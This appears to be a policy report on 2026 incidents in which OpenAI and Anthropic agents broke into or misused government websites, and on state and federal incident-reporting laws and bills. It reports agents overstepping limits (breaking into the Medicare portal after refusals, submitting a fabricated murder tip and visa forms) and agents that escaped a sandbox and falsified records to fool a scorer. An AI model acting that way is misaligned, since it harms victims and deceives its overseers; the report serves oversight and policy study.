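In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government website and went beyond their instructions on several American ones. Anthropic's agents sent bogus forms to public bodies in the United States. In each of these cases that a company has confirmed, the company seems to have identified its own agents first and then told the government. A government targeted by an AI agent should still be better able than Hugging Face to identify the culprit, because it has its own intelligence agencies and can use the law to get a company's records.

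### A question about medical spending

Services Australia, which runs Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance program, has a website where researchers look up aggregate statistics. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent visited the site during an internal test in which OpenAI had asked it to research public medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

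The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent chose to "scale the fence", as deputy prime minister Richard Marles put it in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI later explained that the agent had found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The agent read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back.

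The test file did no known harm, but the agent had written to a government server as well as read from it. Human intruders often write such a file to find out how much control they have.

This is the closest real case to that of the Texas agent. The agent broke in without being asked to, and its only apparent aim was to complete its answer to a request for cost figures. OpenAI says the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company's review found no evidence of access to patient records.

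### Who noticed, and who had to attribute it

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia mailbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily sweep | 84 |
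| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw, tells the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 97 |

Neither Services Australia nor ASD, the country's signals intelligence agency, had noticed the intrusion. Services Australia learned of it from the email and then told ASD. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

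The email also identified who was responsible, so the agencies only had to check this. Services Australia's security team confirmed the flaw with the help of its penetration testers, who look for weaknesses by attacking a system, then checked its logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI admitted. ASD asked OpenAI for context and later assisted a forensic investigation. The documents don't show that any agency was responsible for independently establishing whether a person had directed the agent. OpenAI had the agent's instructions, as in the Hugging Face case.

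Albanese said a taskforce would advise on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the Australian Federal Police.

Services Australia at first handled the breach as an ordinary security problem. On 19 September someone in the minister's office asked Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, whether he had involved the AI Safety Institute. He hadn't, and said the first effort had gone into "verification, mitigation and hunt". Those were sensible priorities for a team with a vulnerable server, but they meant that the institute, the government body most likely to ask why an agent had ignored a refusal, became involved nine days after OpenAI's email.

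McDonald also told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without "mutual agreement". Staff worried that OpenAI would announce it first. OpenAI, the company responsible for the intruder, therefore had some say over when the public would learn of the breach.

The first official account was also incomplete. On 24 September Marles described the agents' dealings with three other government sites, including the Institute of Health and Welfare, as "entirely normal". But the documents released in November record the failed attempt to access the institute's non-public data. They are public only because Senator Fatima Payman requested them and the minister tabled them in parliament.

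### The hearing of 6 October

A parliamentary committee on AI questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he began with an apology. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. That answer suits OpenAI because it makes the late disclosure look generous, but the government's own documents support it. They show no search for an intruder before staff opened the email.

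Kwon gave two explanations for the delay. He said OpenAI wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the victims. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he adds that staff saw "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, so the message went to a mailbox instead of a minister. He conceded that OpenAI should have told the government sooner, even with partial information.

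The hearing also showed how much work it takes to find such cases. OpenAI was reviewing its agents' activity as far back as November 2025, using AI models to search around 50 petabytes of data at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. It had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide. Kwon said OpenAI knew of no Australian cases beyond those already public, which by then involved at least five federal and state websites. No ministry could repeat that search without OpenAI's data and a great deal of computing power, so Australia has to rely on the company's account.

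Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the committee that the company had searched for similar breaches of Australian government systems and found none. His answer covered only Australia. Anthropic had known since late September that its agents had misused American government websites, and it published a report on them three days after the hearing.

The committee did not settle whether OpenAI had broken Australian law, a question the government was still reviewing. Both companies said they would welcome mandatory reporting.

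### The SEC, the Education Department and perhaps the Census Bureau

On 25 September, a day after the Australian announcement, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer on US federal websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes two of them. At the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, agents collected public information and then went beyond their instructions by posting it elsewhere on the internet. At the Department of Education, agents found developer keys, the codes a program uses to identify itself when it requests data, but gathered only public information.

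Other accounts disagree about the second agency. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian-language report, lists the SEC and the Census Bureau among the sites OpenAI named. Actualno's Bulgarian report on OpenAI, citing the German newspaper Bild, says the agents used publicly available credentials at the Census Bureau. The Associated Press may have confused two agencies, or agents may have found keys at both. No public federal document appears to settle the matter.

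In a separate case, Transluce, an organization that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. Actualno identifies the site as that of the department's civil rights office. OpenAI has not confirmed Transluce's account, so the attribution is an outsider's inference.

OpenAI found its own agents' activity and warned the agencies concerned. The SEC said that "no nonpublic information was accessed", and the Education Department said it had found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases. Neither agency claimed to have spotted the agents before the warning or to have worked out whose they were.

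No federal body has publicly taken responsibility for investigating these incidents, which were almost certainly too small for PPD-41 to give any agency the lead. The FBI could have opened a case and CISA could have helped, but the Associated Press mentions neither.

It isn't public whether the agencies logged the events with CISA either, and the rules allow for different answers. The SEC could reasonably have reported nothing, because copying public information doesn't endanger a government system, wherever the copy ends up. The case for reporting the use of developer keys is stronger, because a program that uses someone else's key is getting in without permission, even if the data is free to all. Failed break-ins are routine for a large department, and the record of one may never leave the department's own logs. If an agency did file a report, it could have mentioned the AI only in the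 written description.

### Twenty visa applications and a false tip

Anthropic's report of 9 October describes agents that exploited basic software flaws, got around restrictions on public data and submitted forms they should not have. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that some of these cases involved federal, state and local government websites. Anthropic did not name the agencies, saying that some of the affected parties had asked it not to. But a State Department spokesman said that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 visa applications through a form on the department's website, and that the department never processed them because all were incomplete.

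The same report confirms the fabricated police tip. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's account that the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One page was on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. On 18 July the model filled in the tip form, claiming to recall someone near the scene who matched the description, and left the name and contact fields blank.

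The 72-day figure is also right, although the dates come from the police. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the event, and told the police on 7 October, nine days later.

The police email system had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached an investigator. Police found it only after meeting Anthropic's representatives on 8 October, according to Shore News Network's *AI Is Now Reporting Fake Murders in Philadelphia*. If the filter had let it through, a detective would have seen an anonymous message from a possible witness and had nobody to call back.

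The tip is harder to classify than the Medicare break-in. According to Anthropic, its instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying things or making destructive submissions, but did not forbid it to fill in forms. On a page for collecting tips, the obvious "example task" is to send one. A lawyer could therefore argue that Anthropic had directed this sort of action, and that the October guidance's term "control incident" doesn't apply. The better reading is that nobody told the model to invent a witness, and that any company testing software has an implicit rule against lying to the police. The White House's statement on Anthropic's incidents referred to "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems, and "fraudulent" normally implies intent to deceive.

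It was also not a hack. The police found no unauthorized access to their systems, so federal agencies had no reason to start their procedures for cyber incidents.

### How long each attribution took

The delays below run from the event to the day the company knew its agent was responsible, and then to the day the victim heard. The Medicare figures use Australian dates.

| Incident | Who identified the agent | Days until the company knew | Days until the victim heard |
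|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI and the victim together | 9 | 9 |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | 54 at most | 83 |
| New South Wales government, around the start of October | OpenAI | 2 at most | 2 at most |
| SEC, and Education or Census | OpenAI | Not public | Not public |
| Education Department, failed break-in | Transluce, unconfirmed | Not public | Not public |
| Philadelphia tip | Anthropic | 72 | 81 |
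| State Department visa forms | Anthropic | Not public | Not public |

Medicare and Philadelphia waited about equally long to be told. Anthropic took more than ten weeks to notice the tip and then nine days to report it. OpenAI found the Medicare breach sooner but did not disclose it for at least 29 days. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed this delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Better monitoring would have helped Anthropic notice the tip sooner, and a reporting deadline would have shortened OpenAI's delay in disclosing the breach.

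The New South Wales case suggests that both can shrink. Kwon said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, which let it alert the state government to another hack within 48 hours. The 48-hour figure is OpenAI's own, covers a single incident, and came after public criticism of how the company handled the Medicare case.

No general deadline applied to the older cases. Fortune (2026) reported on 7 September that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. That seems right for federal law, although some states have begun to require reports from certain developers. Fortune compares this with the European Union's AI Act, which gives developers of the most powerful general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident and two days to report the most severe. If OpenAI had had 15 days from when it documented the Medicare breach, its email would have been two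 weeks late. It is unclear, however, whether a break-in that exposed file names would count as "serious".

The problem is probably worse than these delays suggest, because the table includes only incidents that somebody eventually found. A company that kept no transcripts, or never searched them, would have had nothing to tell Services Australia, and the flaw in the portal might still be open.

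## State laws that make a model's own conduct reportable

No federal reporting deadline applied when OpenAI took weeks to tell Services Australia about its agent. Three states have passed laws that set deadlines, but only for the companies that build the most powerful models. California's has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. All three define a reportable incident partly by what a model did, so a developer may have to report an event that had no attacker.

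### California's four kinds of incident

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. It covers "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, such as publishing and following a safety plan. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents", of which the law lists four kinds.

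| Incident | What happened | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of model weights | Someone got into, changed or copied the weights without authorization | Death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophic harm | A "catastrophic risk" came true | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| Loss of control | Not defined | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | The model used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

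A breach of a model's weights would normally involve a human thief. Loss of control and deception concern the model's own conduct, and the federal incident forms have no box for either.

The billion dollars can include intangible property, such as data, but not a fall in a company's share price. A harm that is large enough counts as catastrophic only if the model also did one of three things. The first is giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is evading the control of its developer or user. The third is carrying out, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human".

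That last phrase avoids a problem federal prosecutors have. The federal hacking law requires a person who acted knowingly, whereas a developer applying SB 53 only has to imagine that a person did what the model did. The test is imperfect because theft depends on intent, so the developer must also imagine what that person wanted. But a person who used a stranger's password to copy confidential drawings would be in legal trouble even if he only wanted to price a pump. The list doesn't include lying to the police, so it wouldn't cover Anthropic's false murder tip.

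However, the test is whether anyone supervised the model, not whether anyone ordered the attack. If a gang gives its agents a list of hospitals to attack and then leaves them unsupervised, the attack could qualify even though the AI was a tool. "Loss of control" has a similar weakness. The term is undefined, so one developer might use it for an agent that strayed and another for an agent that an outsider hijacked. An official who found either entry in a report would still have to ask whether anybody directed the model. The federal guidance of October 2026 is stricter because it excludes hijacked agents.

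### Why the Hugging Face break-in didn't count

The law's first big test was the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the breakouts Anthropic and Meta disclosed soon afterwards didn't trigger the law either.

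Nobody was hurt, and the damage seems to have been far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could plausibly have applied.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes the outcome partly to the law, which it says expressly excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only deception, and only during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive the company, so it probably couldn't have relied on the exclusion.

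It is debatable whether the agents deceived OpenAI in the law's sense. Some of them falsified their own records, apparently to fool an automatic scorer rather than a person, but the scorer was OpenAI's. The behavior would also have had to show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the law doesn't specify how to measure an increase. Snow spoke 16 days before the outside investigators published their findings, so he may not have known about the false records. The office later described its position only in general terms, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

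State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the break-in. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down. A spokesperson for Newsom replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law orders the state's Department of Technology to review its definitions of "frontier" models and developers every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The review does not cover the list of incidents, which legislators would have to reopen on their own initiative. About a month after the hack, OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Fortune.

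There is a reasonable case for a high threshold, because an emergency office that received a file on every organization OpenAI has had to notify would have trouble picking out the dangerous cases. But a rule that requires an injury will produce few reports, and they'll come late. The law's preamble says that timely reports let the government monitor "ongoing and emerging risks", and a break-in that hurt nobody is the kind of event that shows a risk emerging.

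### What the Office of Emergency Services can do

A developer must report an incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, which can be a police force instead of the office.

Developers file reports through an online portal on Cal OES's page for the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, and members of the public can use it too. The Ohio utility could therefore report the Texas agent, and volunteers like those who spotted OpenAI's agents on RubyGems could also file reports. Officials must review developers' reports, but they can choose whether to review the public's.

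The law requires the form to cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. The last item helps with attribution by showing whether the developer was also running the model. The form doesn't have to include the victim's name, the agent's instructions or any logs.

SB 53 requires the office to review the reports and, from January 2027, to produce an annual summary with the companies' names removed. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, the aim is to ensure that severe events "are tracked and addressed in a timely manner". The law doesn't let the office demand transcripts or question a company's staff, and it doesn't require the office to decide who was responsible. The developer has in effect already decided that by explaining why the incident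 qualifies.

The office also can't easily tell whether a company that files no reports had anything to report. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Large developers must send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries might give an early warning, but the companies also write them themselves.

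The state attorney general, Rob Bonta, has more power. He can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to report. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but SB 53 sets no penalty if they don't. Bonta can also sue a company that breaks its own published safety plan, which must deal with models that get around oversight during internal use. A break-in that no one had to report could therefore still lead to a lawsuit. He has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face hack, but, like the Senate and FTC inquiries, it came after the company had already come forward.

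### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert. Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, becoming the third state to adopt what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "the same core regulatory template". The four kinds of incident match California's almost word for word.

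| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

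The starting point of the 72 hours matters as much as the length. Under New York's rule, a company with good grounds to suspect an incident would have to report it first and finish checking later. With Services Australia, OpenAI finished checking before it reported.

New York's office can also write rules to ask for more information, including information gathered after an incident. It could probably use that power to obtain the records an investigator needs, such as the agent's instructions, without new legislation. But the act preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. This is an ordinary legal protection, but it means a company can file a report and still dispute who was responsible.

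From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company and must get whatever access the audit reasonably requires. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, OpenAI chose which dates its outside investigators could examine. The audit checks whether the developer follows its safety plan, including its procedures for identifying critical safety incidents. It might reveal that a company has been missing incidents, but the auditor doesn't have to determine what caused them.

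Both states will also require large developers to register and name three contacts for government inquiries, so an investigator who suspected a particular company's model of breaking into a network would at least know whom to ask.

### A $40 million loss and no injuries

Suppose the Texas agent runs on a frontier model and doesn't only copy drawings in Ohio. It also opens the utility's billing system to see how the utility pays for pumps, and it scrambles the customer accounts. Nobody ordered this and nobody is hurt, but restoring the accounts costs $40 million.

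This incident would not be reportable in any of the three states. The agent never touched the model's weights and deceived nobody. It did carry out something like a cyberattack without supervision, but the damage would have to be more than 25 times larger to count as catastrophic. The firm arguably lost control of the agent, but that is reportable only if it causes an injury, and it caused none.

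Small changes to the facts can alter the answer, though not always in the direction one would expect.

| Change to the facts | Reportable in the three states? |
|---|---|
| The damage passes $1 billion | Yes, as catastrophic harm, if the risk was foreseeable |
| The agent also restarts a pump and breaks a worker's wrist | Yes, if this counts as a loss of control |
| The agent hides the login from the Texas firm | No, because the firm isn't the developer |
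| The agent belongs to the developer and disables its monitoring to hide the login | Possibly, as deception, if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |

An incident that breaks someone's wrist can thus be reportable while one that causes $40 million in damage is not. Even when an incident is reportable, the duty falls on the model's developer, which may not know what a customer's agent did in Ohio. The Texas firm, which has the logs, would have no duty to report.

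### Whether a report reaches the FBI or CISA

None of the three laws requires a state to pass incident reports to a federal agency or names a federal recipient. California's office and attorney general, and their counterparts in Illinois, "may" send reports to the federal government after they "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. New York's office may share reports with other government bodies at its discretion. The states could separately make a standing arrangement with CISA or the FBI, and officials may well talk informally.

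The 24-hour warning about imminent danger can go directly to any law enforcement agency with jurisdiction, which could be the FBI. California and Illinois also forbid developers to punish certain safety staff for telling "a federal authority" about a serious danger or a violation. This could sometimes protect an engineer who knew that nobody had ordered a break-in and told the FBI, provided the incident pointed to a catastrophic risk.

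A company can also contact the authorities without being prompted by state law. For example, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about Hugging Face, according to KQED.

In all three states, officials can also let developers follow federal law or guidance instead of the state's reporting rules, if the federal standards are at least roughly equal. New York would still receive a copy of each report. The October guidance probably wouldn't qualify because it is voluntary, and Illinois also requires independent audits. Existing federal reporting rules are mostly about victims. A new federal law could meet the states' standards or override their laws, and bills in Congress take both approaches.

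## Federal bills and the Super Intelligence Force

Members of Congress have proposed two new boards to investigate serious cyber incidents, a law to punish companies whose AI agents hack, and a national duty to report dangerous incidents involving AI models. Congress doesn't appear to have passed any of these by early December 2026. Bills still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. The White House has set up a task force that is reviewing how the government learns of AI incidents.

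### The board that Homeland Security disbanded

The proposed boards have a precedent in the Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to create in May 2021, after SolarWinds. It began work in 2022 and was modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates the causes of plane crashes and leaves legal fault to the courts. Officials from agencies such as the FBI, CISA and the NSA sat on the cyber board alongside people from technology and security companies.

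Biden required the Homeland Security secretary to convene the board after any significant incident for which a Cyber UCG formed under PPD-41, and allowed the secretary to convene it at other times. Neither provision required a human attacker, so the board could have reviewed a break-in by an undirected AI agent.

Its best-known report, published in 2024, dealt with the theft of US officials' email from Microsoft's cloud service by a group linked to China. The board largely accepted that attribution and concentrated on how the group got in, concluding that a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft had made the theft possible. A review of the Texas case would also need to separate who broke in from who let it happen, because the agent broke in but the engineering firm may be answerable for allowing it.

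The board couldn't compel anyone to give evidence. Like CTIIC, it was easy to close because it existed only by executive order. DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have written the board into the Homeland Security Act, but Congress didn't pass it. In January 2025 DHS dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board, which was then investigating Salt Typhoon. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face eighteen months later, no standing federal body had the job of reviewing the incident and publishing an account of it.

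### Two bills for a new board

Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov, it would create an independent five-member board that could issue subpoenas. The board would also examine near-misses, weaknesses common to several industries, and failures in the government's own oversight and response.

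On 18 November Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would put a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. The board would find the causes of significant incidents and recommend ways to prevent more of them. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the bill has rules on board members' conflicts of interest, which PPD-41's rules for a Cyber UCG don't cover.

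| | Cyber Safety Review Board | Markey's bill | ROOT CAUSE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Department of Homeland Security | Independent | CISA |
| What starts an inquiry | A Cyber UCG, or a decision by the president or the secretary | A major incident in federal civilian systems or others, particularly critical infrastructure | A significant incident that meets published criteria, and a majority vote of the board |
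| Power to get evidence | Voluntary cooperation | Subpoenas | Rules on access to information; published accounts mention no subpoenas |
| Effect of its findings | Recommendations | Public findings and recommendations; no power to regulate | Recommendations; no enforcement, and no civil or criminal liability |
| Status | Disbanded in January 2025 | Proposed in September 2026 | Introduced on 18 November 2026 |

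As ExecutiveGov describes it, Markey's bill covers incidents according to which systems they affect, so the kind of attacker shouldn't matter. Markey's board could investigate the Texas agent if the damage in Ohio was major, but copied drawings probably wouldn't count as major damage.

The ROOT CAUSE Act refers to AI more directly. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, the bill's board would examine incidents including attacks "linked to" cyber terrorism or AI. That phrase would cover an agent that nobody directed, as well as attacks in which AI was only a tool or a target. The bill's own wording may differ. Luttrell was thinking of human enemies when he introduced the bill, since he spoke of warfare and of "our adversaries" becoming more sophisticated.

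As described by their sponsors and the press, neither bill has a separate category for an AI acting alone. That omission would matter less for a board than for an incident form, because a board writes a narrative and can explain that no one directed the AI.

The more important difference is the subpoena, because a company that ran an undirected agent can currently choose what to show investigators. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI picked the dates its outside investigators could examine, whereas Markey's board could have set its own. A board inside CISA would have easier access to CISA's staff and to victims' reports, but unless the bill's rules on information let it compel disclosure, it would depend on the Texas firm's voluntary cooperation. It would also be in an awkward position if CISA's own response had gone wrong.

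Keeping liability out of the findings is useful because an engineer who fears a lawsuit will say less about why an agent had unrestricted internet access, and the board needs that answer more than it needs someone to punish. The majority vote is a weaker feature because members could decline to investigate an incident that embarrassed a prominent American company, although the published criteria would make such a refusal easier to criticize.

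Markey's bill would also set up a voluntary, anonymous system for reporting near-misses, which are events that could have disrupted critical systems or exposed sensitive information. The October guidance uses the same term for cases where an agent nearly caused a control incident, and some events might fit both definitions. Anonymity would make a company more willing to report a near-miss, but it would prevent an investigator from asking what the company's other agents were doing.

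Neither board would replace the FBI in the first days of an incident. The old board took more than seven months to complete its Microsoft review, and a board that waits for investigators to finish will take longer. Such a board would more likely check an attribution that a company has already made.

House Republicans introduced three other cybersecurity bills alongside the ROOT CAUSE Act. One of them, the AI INSIGHT Act, would help provide evidence for attribution by requiring agencies to identify the AI agents on federal civilian networks, limit their access and monitor what they do. Its sponsor, Matt Van Epps, described each agent as "a new potential target for adversaries", so he was concerned about hijacking. But the monitoring records would also show whether the Bureau of Reclamation's maintenance agent had searched personnel files on somebody's orders.

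### Charging someone for what an agent did

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes "whoever" commits the offenses it lists. In federal statutes that word normally includes companies as well as people, but a language model is neither, and a court couldn't fine or imprison it. Prosecutors therefore need a person or company with a guilty state of mind. Even where the act punishes reckless damage, the unauthorized access that led to it must have been intentional. The Texas employee intended to get a price for a pump. Unless prosecutors could show that he or the firm wanted the break-in, the act probably wouldn't apply to anyone.

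Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced a bill to close this gap in early October 2026. According to MeriTalk, their AI Agent Accountability Act would have three main parts.

- **Operators** would fall under provisions of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if they knowingly ran an AI agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss.
- **Developers** would be liable, in criminal and civil cases, if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.
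- **The US attorney general and state attorneys general** could sue to stop operators and developers from committing, attempting or conspiring to commit hacking offenses.

In MeriTalk's summary, "recklessly" describes the agent's conduct rather than the operator's. Recklessness in criminal law usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, and a court would struggle to decide whether a program had done that. The Hugging Face transcripts, in which agents recognized that the attack was unethical and carried on, might be relevant to that question. Courts would find it much easier if the recklessness had to be the operator's. Prosecutors would then have to show that the Texas firm knew its agent might break into something and ran it anyway. The test for developers avoids the difficulty, because it concerns only what the company knew and what precautions it took.

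Hawley argues that the law should treat AI agents as products when it assigns responsibility for harm. When a ladder collapses, a court can hold the manufacturer liable without considering whether the product had any intent. Victims can't sue under current hacking law for negligent software design, but the Hawley-Murphy bill would base liability on a developer's failure to include safeguards.

Yet both senators also describe the agents as the attackers. "These AI agents are committing cyberattacks," Hawley said, and Murphy spoke of holding companies and executives accountable "when AI agents conduct dangerous cyberattacks". An agent can be both a product and an attacker, because it can cause damage for which a company is legally responsible. Calling the agent a product settles who is liable, but investigators would still have to establish that the agent carried out the attack.

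The bill would also give the FBI a next step when it finds that nobody ordered an intrusion, which is to examine the precautions the operator and developer took. Evidence that a person directed the intrusion would lead to an ordinary hacking case.

The people who would face prosecution also keep the evidence. The October guidance calls for companies to voluntarily explain any control incident, but a developer might reasonably hesitate to send CAISSI a document that prosecutors could use to convict its executives. The developer would also have a stronger reason to blame an outsider's hidden instructions. Liability needs to come with a duty to preserve the agent's records, or companies that keep few logs will be safer than those that keep many. MeriTalk's account of the bill mentions no such duty. It is also unclear whether the president would sign the bill, since he has repeatedly rejected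 proposals for more AI regulation.

### What developers would have to report

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would require developers to report a critical safety incident to CAISSI (then called CAISI) within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office adds that violations could bring fines of up to $1 million a day, and that state attorneys general could choose to receive the reports.

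The summary lists "critical safety incident" among the draft's defined terms but doesn't give the definition. The term and both deadlines match California's. If the definition covers the same incidents, a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would go unreported under federal law, as it did in California.

The draft would also override, for three years, state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models, probably including the reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois. New York and Illinois will require a report within 72 hours, so the federal deadline could be slower than the ones it replaced. But a federal office would receive every report, including those from developers in states without such a law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft's rules with the states' and treats incident reporting as one of the provisions that matter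 most to developers.

The draft does require independent auditors, licensed by CAISSI, to check whether large developers follow their own safety frameworks. The auditors could refer violations to the attorney general. Like the auditors in Illinois, they would examine a company's procedures but wouldn't have to determine who or what caused an intrusion.

The discussion draft invites comments and has no legal standing. Its sponsors didn't say when they would introduce it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. They have since turned one part, on independent audits and transparency reports, into a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. That bill may include the duty to report incidents, because the draft put incident reports and transparency reports in the same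 section.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wanted a separate bill on incident reporting because it might attract more support from both parties, according to PYMNTS, citing Reuters. In July, days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, he and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the bill would require incidents to be reported and let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or shut down models it considers too dangerous. Such an order wouldn't depend on attribution. It would be most useful when many copies of an agent were misbehaving at once, whether or not somebody had told them to.

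The executive branch has not imposed a comparable duty. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, assigns a great deal of work on AI and cybersecurity, but none of it requires a company or an agency to report an incident:

- The Treasury, with the NSA, CISA and others, had to form a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates their repair. Companies take part voluntarily.
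- CISA had to issue directives on defending civilian agencies' systems. It responded with one that ranks repairs by risk, because AI has shortened the time attackers need to exploit a newly published fix.
- The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" on the basis of classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers may give the government early access to those models for up to 30 days.
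- The attorney general must prioritize cases against "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into a computer.

The last instruction mentions AI agents only as something a human criminal might use. The clearinghouse could receive the software flaw that OpenAI's agents used to escape their test, and would want it fixed quickly, but its staff don't have to ask who or what exploited it. The classified tests could help with attribution indirectly. If a company claimed that its agent had carried out a complicated intrusion unaided, the NSA might know from them whether the model was capable of it.

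### The Super Intelligence Force

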